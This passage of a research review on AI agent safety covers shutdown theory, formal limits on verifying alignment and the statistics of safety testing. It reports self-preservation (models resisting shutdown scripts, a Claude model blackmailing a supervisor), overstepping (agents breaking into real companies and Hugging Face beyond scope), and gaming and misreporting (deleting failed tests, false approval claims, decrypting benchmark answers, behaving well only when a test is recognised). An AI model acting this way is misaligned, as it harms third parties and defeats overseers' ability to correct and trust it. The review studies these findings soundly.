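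Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem ignores the effect of asking an agent to shut down. A dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but it drops the food when told to. A shutdown order likewise changes what an agent believes, as in the off-switch game, because the people who give it probably see a danger. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish between interfering with a shutdown button before anyone has asked it to stop and interfering afterwards. This violates Thornley's assumption that the agent cares only about the outcomes of its actions.

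Thorstad disputes the claim that it is difficult to build competent agents that stop when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. The objection has force because the theorem alone cannot show that agents would ignore an urgent and well-explained order. But it works only for agents that give people's wishes enough weight, and developers have not yet ensured that agents do. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then joined in. Those agents disregarded an operator's evident wishes, but nobody ordered them to stop, so it is unknown how they would have responded to a direct order.

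### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes removing the preference that the theorem depends on. The agent would prefer one possible history to another only if both are equally long. It could prefer a five-hour run that completes more work to a five-hour run that completes less, but it would have no preference between a five-hour run and a two-hour run.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and an extra $10 a year for the lawyer wouldn't change that. If they considered the two careers exactly equal, the $10 would decide it. Likewise, an agent that is indifferent to shutdown would prefer to continue if continuing offered any small advantage. Philosophers call preferences incomplete when some options can't be ranked, even as equal.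 *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, after recasting the shutdown problem as a game in which an AI assists a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in 2026, in work that Thorstad describes. They trained small agents to collect coins on a grid, where stepping on a button made the game last longer. The training discounted the reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length, to teach the agents to vary it at random. The team then measured two properties. Neutrality is how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

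−Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

One measure scores how evenly an agent chooses between game lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, the maximum, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The other measure, usefulness, is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a game of the chosen length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

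Thorstad objects that an agent can get full marks on this measure of usefulness while collecting fewer coins than an ordinary agent would. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets full marks because it collects every coin possible at each length. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

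How much this matters depends on who decides how long an agent runs. If the operator decides, a neutral agent performs no worse, since it still does its best in the time available. Neutrality is a drawback for agents that have to keep themselves running, such as a robot that must recharge its battery to finish cleaning a building. The grid experiments also leave much untested, because an agent with shell access can affect its running time in far more ways than by stepping on one button.

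### Shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, which ran the self-replication experiment described earlier, has also run the most extensive test of whether language models accept shutdown. It asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the 13, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

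In those runs nobody had told the models to let the shutdown happen. Palisade then added instructions that did, with these results:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | | | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | | | 2% |

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, replied in 2025 that the models had resisted because the instructions were ambiguous. A model asked to finish a set of problems might reasonably have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. When they told three leading models to comply by requesting the next problem as usual, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace the model. A model trying to preserve itself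 should have resisted more after hearing that, so the result counts against self-preservation as the explanation.

Thorstad adds that Palisade studied one harmless task, and that under explicit instructions most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. Both points limit what the experiment can show about catastrophes. An earlier experiment by Anthropic involved higher stakes. A Claude 4 model with access to a fictional company's emails learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This result is harder to attribute to unclear instructions, but it also comes from a scenario that researchers constructed.

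The ambiguity does more to explain the models' resistance than to excuse it, because operators also give ambiguous orders, especially in a hurry. An agent is easier to control if it treats an unclear order to stop as a reason to stop and ask. Small rates of resistance also add up when many copies are running. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had a 2% chance of carrying on after an order to stop, about 24 would do so on average.

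OpenAI and xAI released o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 in 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The newer evidence comes from incidents in which agents had reason to stop but were not ordered to. In the exercises that Anthropic reported, only one of the three models involved stopped because it recognised that its target was real, and by then it had already broken into a company's application.

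## What can be proved about an agent's behaviour

Experiments and incidents show how agents behaved in particular situations, whereas a proof could cover situations that nobody has observed. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) compares an alignment guarantee to the proof that a sorting program works. People can rely on the program because the proof covers every list it could receive, however few anyone has tried. An alignment guarantee of the same strength would cover everything an agent could encounter.

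### What a proof needs

A proof about an agent starts from three descriptions. The specification states exactly what the agent must and must not do. The system model describes the agent, including its harness. The world model describes the effects of the agent's actions. For a sorting program, all three are short. The output must be in order, the system is a page of code, and the world is a single list.

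Suppose the office manager wants proof that the agent looking for printer paper will never spend money. If the agent can only read one shop's catalogue, the specification can forbid purchase requests, and the world model needs to describe little more than the catalogue. An agent with a browser, an email account and a shell could also spend money by accepting a quotation, renting a server or letting a free trial run out. The specification must cover all of these, and the world model must predict how shops, banks and other people's software respond.

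The system model is also difficult, because a language model may have billions of parameters. But its developer has a complete copy of it, while nobody has a complete copy of the internet. Proving that the fitness-class agent would harm no other customer would have required knowing that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place.

Some of the facts a world model needs may not exist yet. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how proteins interact. The work may be harmless today but become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. Großmann adds that human values are an unstable specification, since people disagree about them and revise them over time, partly under the influence of AI. This objection is much weaker for narrow limits, because hardly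 anyone would dispute, for example, that OpenAI's agents should have stayed out of Hugging Face.

### Harm and the halting problem

Even with a perfect specification and a perfect world model, no general method can determine which programs are harmful. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper must enforce a clear rule that no program may ever open a certain safe.

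Take any computation C, such as a search for a number with some rare property. Nobody may know whether C will ever finish. Now write this program:

```
Run C with its access to the outside world cut off.
If C finishes, open the safe.
```

C cannot open the safe itself, so the program opens the safe if C finishes and leaves it closed if C runs for ever.

Suppose someone has built a perfect harm checker, which reads any program and correctly determines, in finite time, whether it will open the safe. To learn whether C finishes, we could write the program above and give it to the checker without running it. The verdict "harmful" would mean that C finishes, and "harmless" would mean that it never does. Because this works for every C, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given computation finishes.

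Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. If such a solver existed, we could write a program G that reads another program's text and uses the solver to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, G runs for ever, and if it is no, G stops. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the solver predicts. The solver is wrong about G, so there is no perfect solver and no perfect harm checker. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

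Pérez-Acle takes this reduction from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. The reduction shows that nobody can build a general test for harmful programs. It does not by itself show that containment is impossible, because blocking every program's access to a resource stops the harmful ones from using it, even if nobody can identify them.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends undecidability to any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning a property that some programs have and others lack. Examples include "never opens the safe" and any useful definition of alignment that depends on behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction to open the safe. Anyone can check for that instruction, and a program without it will never open the safe.

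C can be quite ordinary. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks every even number from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. Any practical test run would therefore end with the safe closed, but the program is harmless only if the conjecture is true. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is harmless, but it would not settle the question for countless others.

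### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle then asks which verdicts a gatekeeper could support with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Anyone can confirm that a program opens the safe by running it up to that step, but no finite run can show that the safe will stay closed for ever, because the next step might open it.

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
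|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but checking can take about T steps |

Some leaks of a secret are easy to expose, for example when the two reports contain different words. But if one report stops earlier than the other, the gatekeeper cannot always tell whether the report is complete or the program is just slow. Similarly, an unanswered request may still be answered later.

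The results assume that programs can perform any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory, and that the rule concerns only visible behaviour. Under these assumptions, a rulebook of any length that never approves a harmful program also fails to approve at least one harmless program. Pérez-Acle constructs such a program for any given rulebook. It searches for the rulebook's approval of itself and opens the safe if it finds that approval. Approval would make the program harmful, so the rulebook never approves it and the program never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

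Pérez-Acle's practical lesson for people who write rules is that evidence can confirm compliance when a program complies through a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before it does anything else. An operator can therefore get firm evidence that an agent asked for approval, but not general evidence that it will never do harm.

### Finite computers and the cost of checking

Real computers have limited memory, so questions about their behaviour are decidable in principle. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models fall outside Rice's theorem because they take in a limited amount of text and compute with limited numerical precision. An agent that can write and run programs comes closer to the theorem's assumptions, but it also runs on finite machines. In both cases, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer such questions.

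A time limit of T steps makes Pérez-Acle's rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run each program for T steps in a sandbox. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. A faster checker fails on a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was right at every limit, and the other seven were wrong every time.

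Ordinary programs were far easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. An eight-step test caught every unsafe program that was four instructions long but missed 30% of those with 24 instructions. These results are weak evidence about an agent that is looking for a way past its checker, as OpenAI's agents were in July.

Agarwal describes a trilemma in checking whether a system is aligned. A sound checker never approves a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in reasonable time even as systems grow. A checker can have any two of these properties, but not all three. One that approves everything is complete and tractable but not sound. Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Tools that examine a limited range of inputs are sound and tractable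 but leave the rest uncertified. For ordinary neural networks, this limit depends on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

Agarwal's other theorem is narrower than its presentation suggests, because it concerns a checker that sees only a system's answers to finitely many inputs. Suppose a system outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a number θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers except for inputs between those values, so a checker that tries no input in that gap cannot tell them apart. But someone who can read θ can tell immediately whether the system is aligned. The theorem therefore limits what testing from outside can establish, but doesn't rule out proofs that use the system's internals.

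*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) also proves a hardness result by turning a logical formula into an agent. The agent acts safely on an input if the formula is true for that input and unsafely otherwise, so proving the agent safe means proving that the formula is always true. This problem is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples for every formula. The proof assumes that the agent can represent any logical formula over m bits of input and that the tolerated share of unsafe inputs is below 2⁻ᵐ, so no input may be unsafe.

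The proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits, because at 30 bits 2⁻ᵐ is already below one in a billion. Yao is therefore wrong that this tolerance falls in the hard range for any sufficiently complex system; it leaves that range as inputs get longer. A 29-bit input has about 537 million possible values, and a computer can check them all.

Yao's claim that the safe settings of a network's parameters have measure zero, so that a random choice would almost certainly miss them, also fails. Yao argues that a small change to the parameters can always reduce the safety margin below what is required. But if a network has margin to spare, sufficiently small changes leave it safe, so the safe settings around it fill a region of positive size. In Yao's own simulation, which used a looser definition of safety, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) were safe, whereas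 a set of measure zero would be expected to yield none.

Nayebi (2026) concludes in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* that when the number of possible states is large and samples are finite, rare states with high losses get too little attention and reward hacking becomes inevitable somewhere. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases instead of spreading it evenly.

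### Agents that change themselves

A proof about today's version of an agent may not cover tomorrow's, especially if the agent can rewrite its own code or instructions. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to this problem. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given kind of self-modification preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The theorem assumes that:

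- the effect of a change depends on what the program does, not on how its code is written
- the change makes at least one safe program unsafe
- a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and still does after the change

The last assumption excludes rules such as "never open the safe", which a program obeys by doing nothing. The theorem also does not establish that nobody can tell whether a program known to be safe will stay safe after a change, which is the conclusion that matters most to an operator. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change removes all its answers but one. This change makes every safe program unsafe, so the outcome is known in advance.

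A different construction does support that conclusion. A program that runs C and prints "done" if C finishes never opens the safe, so it is harmless whatever C does. If the next update replaces printing with opening the safe, the updated program is harmful if and only if C finishes. No general method can therefore tell which harmless programs this update will make harmful.

An agent could keep changing behind a fixed filter that it cannot alter, and the filter's guarantee would apply to every version. Gumbau Mezquita's inference that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate is therefore too strong. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting self-modification can avoid the theorem, though it reduces the agent's capacity for self-improvement.

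The paper also argues that supervision by another AI cannot close the gap, because a supervisor able to understand everything a general agent does would be just as hard to certify. This is a good objection to relying on a chain of ever more capable supervisors, but a weaker one to using a simple supervisor that only has to block certain actions.

### Agents that behave alike under test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what people can infer about an agent from its behaviour alone. In one example, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in real use they appear only half the time. Two different agents behave perfectly in the tests. One always avoids the lava, while the other avoids it when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

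The theorem behind this example assumes that testers observe finitely many situations, that agents can respond to clues that they are being tested, and that there are two agents that behave identically in the observed situations but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test limited to the observed situations can tell the two agents apart. This conclusion depends mainly on the last assumption, which already grants that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility.

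To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when prompts conveyed the same meaning without the signal. Santos-Grueiro designed the training to produce this result, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much testing can change an agent's behaviour:

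V ≤ √(2 × I)

The quantity I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test or in real use, if both are equally likely beforehand. V is the largest difference this information can make to the probability of any action or set of actions. If I is 0.005 bits, V is at most 0.1, so an action that never occurs in tests can occur at most 10% of the time in real use. Developers can therefore prove more from a test by making it harder to distinguish from real use. This is difficult for agents with broad access, because each web page or file they open may contain another clue.

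### Proofs about particular programs

None of these theorems prevents someone from proving that one particular program is safe. They rule out a single method that works for all programs, and a gatekeeper can do without one. In Pérez-Acle's terms, it needs a list A that satisfies:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper must admit every program in O and may admit only programs in P. If the office only needs programs that add up prices, the gatekeeper can admit such programs when they are written in a simple, recognisable form and refuse everything else.

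Software companies already use the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's core and admits only those it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof of its safety, which is much easier to check than to find.

The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some harmless programs. The share rejected can be small when programs are simple. Pérez-Acle's cautious methods classified 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs as safe or unsafe, with no errors. But the share can also grow quickly. A crude rule that admitted only systems with no forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. If an operator wants an agent to solve unfamiliar problems, the gatekeeper may reject the most useful programs.

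A correct proof can also depend on a condition that often fails. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents a certificate for how sensitive a language-model system is to edits of its input. The mathematics is valid, but its central condition held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs and only 20% to 30% of short queries designed to cause trouble, which are the inputs an attacker would naturally choose.

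### Systems that always halt

Another reply is to build only systems for which the question is decidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide for every possible AI whether it is aligned. They propose assembling systems from components with proven properties and requiring every system to finish in a finite number of steps. An ordinary neural network meets the second requirement because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input.

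If the input also has a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ possibilities. In practice, the number quickly becomes too large to check as L grows. An input of 34 characters, at eight bits each, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A judge function J receives the input and the proposed output, and approves or rejects the pair. If J rejects it, the system returns a safe substitute that J approves. Every output then satisfies J, whatever the network has learned, so the only thing to prove about the network is that it halts. The filter requires extra computation, and the substitutes may make the system less useful.

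The larger difficulty is that the proof takes the judge J as given. If a model must output a probability, J only has to check that the number lies between 0 and 1. But before an agent sends an email or cancels a booking, J would have to predict what will happen next, so it would need the missing specification and world model.

An agent may run indefinitely even though each call to its model finishes. The harness can keep calling the model, and the agent may start other programs that continue without it. To guarantee halting, the operator has to limit the whole run, including those programs.

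Gumbau Mezquita objects that a finite machine is decidable only one configuration at a time, that checking even one configuration can be intractable, and that certifying a system across all possible finite configurations is again undecidable. An operator with a fixed set of machines doesn't need a guarantee that covers every possible configuration. The objection matters more if the agent can rent computers and install software, because nobody then knows in advance which configuration it will run on. Limiting an agent's access can therefore make its behaviour easier to prove, as well as reduce the damage it can do.

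### Guarantees relative to a world model

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. As Großmann describes it, the approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give quantitative guarantees. A developer might prove that the probability of harm stays below some limit ε if the world behaves as the model predicts, rather than proving that harm is impossible.

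The proviso can easily dominate the result. Let δ be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If the proof holds whenever the model is right, then:

probability of a violation ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, the bound is just over 1%. A stronger proof would barely lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the world model. The verifier cannot calculate δ from inside that model.

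This approach therefore suits well-understood settings that change slowly. It is much weaker for an agent on the open internet, where Großmann considers a sufficiently accurate world model a strong assumption. In Anthropic's cyber exercises, for instance, even the developer wrongly believed that the test machines had no internet access. A logically valid proof based on that belief could still have missed the attacks on real companies.

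### From one agent to a society

Großmann's most distinctive argument is that alignment does not compose. A guarantee that each agent is aligned does not extend to the group they form, and a guarantee for the group does not extend to the society it joins. People therefore have to establish safety separately at each level.

One of Großmann's examples is software that decides where to send police. Officers record more crime where the software sends more of them, the records feed back into the software, and it sends still more. This can happen even if the records accurately reflect the crime in each place they patrol. The fault lies in how the software and its surroundings affect each other, which a proof about the software alone would not cover.

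The evidence about AI agents is weaker. Großmann cites experiments in which conformity pushed groups away from their members' default positions, or in which the order of interaction changed a group's decision. Großmann also cites the earlier finding by Shen and colleagues that teams can be less aligned than single agents, but concedes that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies show that safety training may not hold when agents interact, but not that perfectly aligned agents can form a harmful group.

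Whether a guarantee about individual agents extends to a group also depends on what it covers. If no agent in a group can send money, and the agents cannot gain further access, the group cannot send money either. But two agents that are each unable to assemble a running copy of a model may be able to do it together. Großmann's argument is strongest for harms that arise from combined actions, and it is not a reason to abandon limits that hold for every agent separately.

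Guarantees can also carry over in part. Suppose each of n agents does its part correctly with probability p, and nobody knows how their failures are related. The probability that they all succeed is at least:

1 − n × (1 − p)

or zero, if this is negative. Ten agents that are each 99% reliable all succeed at least 90% of the time. If each is 90% reliable, the guaranteed minimum is zero, because each agent could fail on a different tenth of the tasks. Multiplying the probabilities would give 35%, but only independence would justify that.

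*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) likewise finds that bounds without assumptions are often zero, and rejects simple multiplication as unsafe. It proposes certificates for a whole system of agents, based on measurements of how its parts perform on the same tasks. This shows that guarantees can extend beyond a single agent. But each certificate applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used to obtain it, so upgrading even one model voids it.

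## What testing can show about an agent's behaviour

When nobody can prove that an agent will stay within its limits, developers can run it many times and count the failures. A record without failures should reassure an operator more if there were many runs, if they closely resembled real use, and if the agent does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

### What a clean record rules out

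Suppose an agent breaks a limit in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that N runs all pass is (1 − p)^N, the same formula that earlier gave the chance of getting through one long task. If no run fails, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

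For large N the solution is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 141,006 | 0.0021% | 21 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/N.

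The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. Anthropic knew of no break-ins during its cybersecurity exercises until it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with break-ins. Applying the rule to the apparently clean record would have put the rate at no more than 2.1 in 100,000, half the rate the review found. If reviewers notice only a share d of the failures, the bound for N runs becomes 3/(d × N).

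### Six runs in 141,006

Six failures in 141,006 runs is a rate of 4.3 in 100,000. Six failures would be plausible if the expected number were anywhere from 2.2 to 13.1, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000.

That range assumes the runs were independent, but four of the six repeated one exercise and hit the same organisation. If we count the three incidents instead of the six runs, the rate is 2.1 in 100,000, with a range of 0.4 to 6.2. Even this count overstates the number of independent events, because a single misunderstanding about internet access led to all three incidents.

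A record without failures is also weaker evidence when exercises are repeated. Suppose that 141,000 runs consist of 1,410 exercises repeated 100 times each, and that an agent always behaves the same way in a given exercise. The testers then have only 1,410 independent observations. If they see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.2%, a hundred times higher than it would be for 141,000 independent runs.

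The rate also depends on which runs go into the total. All six break-ins happened in runs where an internet connection was open by mistake. If, say, 1,000 of the runs had this fault, the rate among them would be 0.6%.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) exercise shows how much the test setting matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a range of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. This is nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's own review. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, the exercise was hard, and "unsanctioned action" covers more than break-ins. Neither rate measures how often Claude models fail in general.

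### From the test to ordinary use

An agent's overall failure rate is an average over the situations it meets, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1% of blocked tasks and never otherwise. If one test task in 1,000 is blocked, testers will measure one failure per 100,000 tasks. In an office where one task in ten is blocked, the same agent will fail 100 times per 100,000 tasks.

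Anthropic's figure could therefore lead an operator to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Few users give an agent false information about its surroundings or ask it to attack a computer, so break-ins are probably rarer in ordinary use. But an office agent may hold passwords and a payment card, and it can overstep in many ways that a count of break-ins leaves out.

Records of real work avoid this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported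 that it had converted the tests. At a million sessions a day, a rate of 2% would mean 20,000 cases of each kind daily. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own traffic, so the rate may differ elsewhere. These failures are also mostly much milder than a break-in.

Most of the 40 safety benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed run the agent in a sandbox, an artificial test environment. The team also ran twelve models through four benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.10, below the roughly 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings. Because the benchmarks cover different risks, a model can do well on one and badly on another. An operator who reads that a model is "safer" therefore needs to know which risk the test covered.

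### How often models recognise a test

A test predicts an agent's real behaviour poorly if the agent can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

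These scores measure what models can do when someone asks. They don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted. Developers usually estimate that by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition that the model leaves unstated. The gap can be large. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models:

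| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer who counted only the remarks would have concluded that recognition of tests had fallen by four fifths, although the ability to recognise them had more than tripled.

Researchers hope to use a model's internal activity to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. To check whether current methods can do this, Donnelly and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 91% of answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam and in 8% of ordinary chats. The team then applied three families of methods to the model's internal activity before the point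 where the sign could appear, but none could reliably predict whether it would.

The sign is an imperfect label of whether a model recognises a test, especially for agents. In one set of agent tests, the original model mentioned in 13.5% of runs that someone was evaluating it, but the retrained model never added the sign unless its instructions prompted it to. Either the training had weakened the model's recognition of such tests, or the model recognised them without adding the sign.

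The newest figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scored them. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Donnelly and colleagues' result is a reason to treat such readings with caution, though they tested different methods on a different model. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether recognising the test made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

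### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it fails in a share p of the others, testers will observe a failure rate of:

(1 − r) × p

The true rate in unrecognised situations is 1.8 times the rate measured in tests if r is 45.5%, and 100 times if r is 99%.

Real models do not follow such a simple rule. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that disagree about how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. One found that when open-weight reasoning models state that they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do in benchmarks. Another found that it makes Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and a third found that reasoning about being tested makes models less likely to act covertly.

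A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can change between versions. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two Claude models in an environment that tempts an agent to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With this line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who used only environments recognisable as tests would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment. In most other environments, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat hardly at all, and peralice at first thought the few reported cases were errors by the grader, but then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed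 its own solutions.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling an agent only that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may, for example, ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

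Recognising a test of skill can inflate an agent's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web but worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score on those questions no longer measured its ability to search.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they re-created AISI's exercise as a simulation to test whether a model's belief that nothing was real excuses its behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would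 harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the agent recognises the test, because an agent that behaves well only under observation would do the same.

### Testing the model or the product

Anthropic, like OpenAI and AISI, had switched off some safeguards for its exercises. The models had their safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring used in the company's released products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional production safeguards.

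Such a test measures the model, whereas a customer uses a model together with its safeguards. If the model fails at a rate p and the safeguards block a share c of those failures, the product fails at a rate of:

(1 − c) × p

With p at 4.3 in 100,000 and c at 90%, failures get past the safeguards 4.3 times in a million. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. That would make c very high for break-ins, but classifiers that look for cyberattacks may not stop an agent from deleting the wrong database. An operator needs to know c for the failures that matter in its own work, and can learn it only by testing the agent and its safeguards together.

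Results from tests without safeguards are still useful. They show how much depends on the safeguards. They also describe the systems that developers run during testing, and those systems caused the July incidents.

### How strong the published evidence is

The review by Uuk and colleagues, published in October 2026, grades how well such experiments support concerns about loss of control. It rates 19 studies of eight properties on three kinds of validity: construct (whether a study measures the intended property), content (whether it covers the whole property) and external (whether its results would hold outside the experiment).

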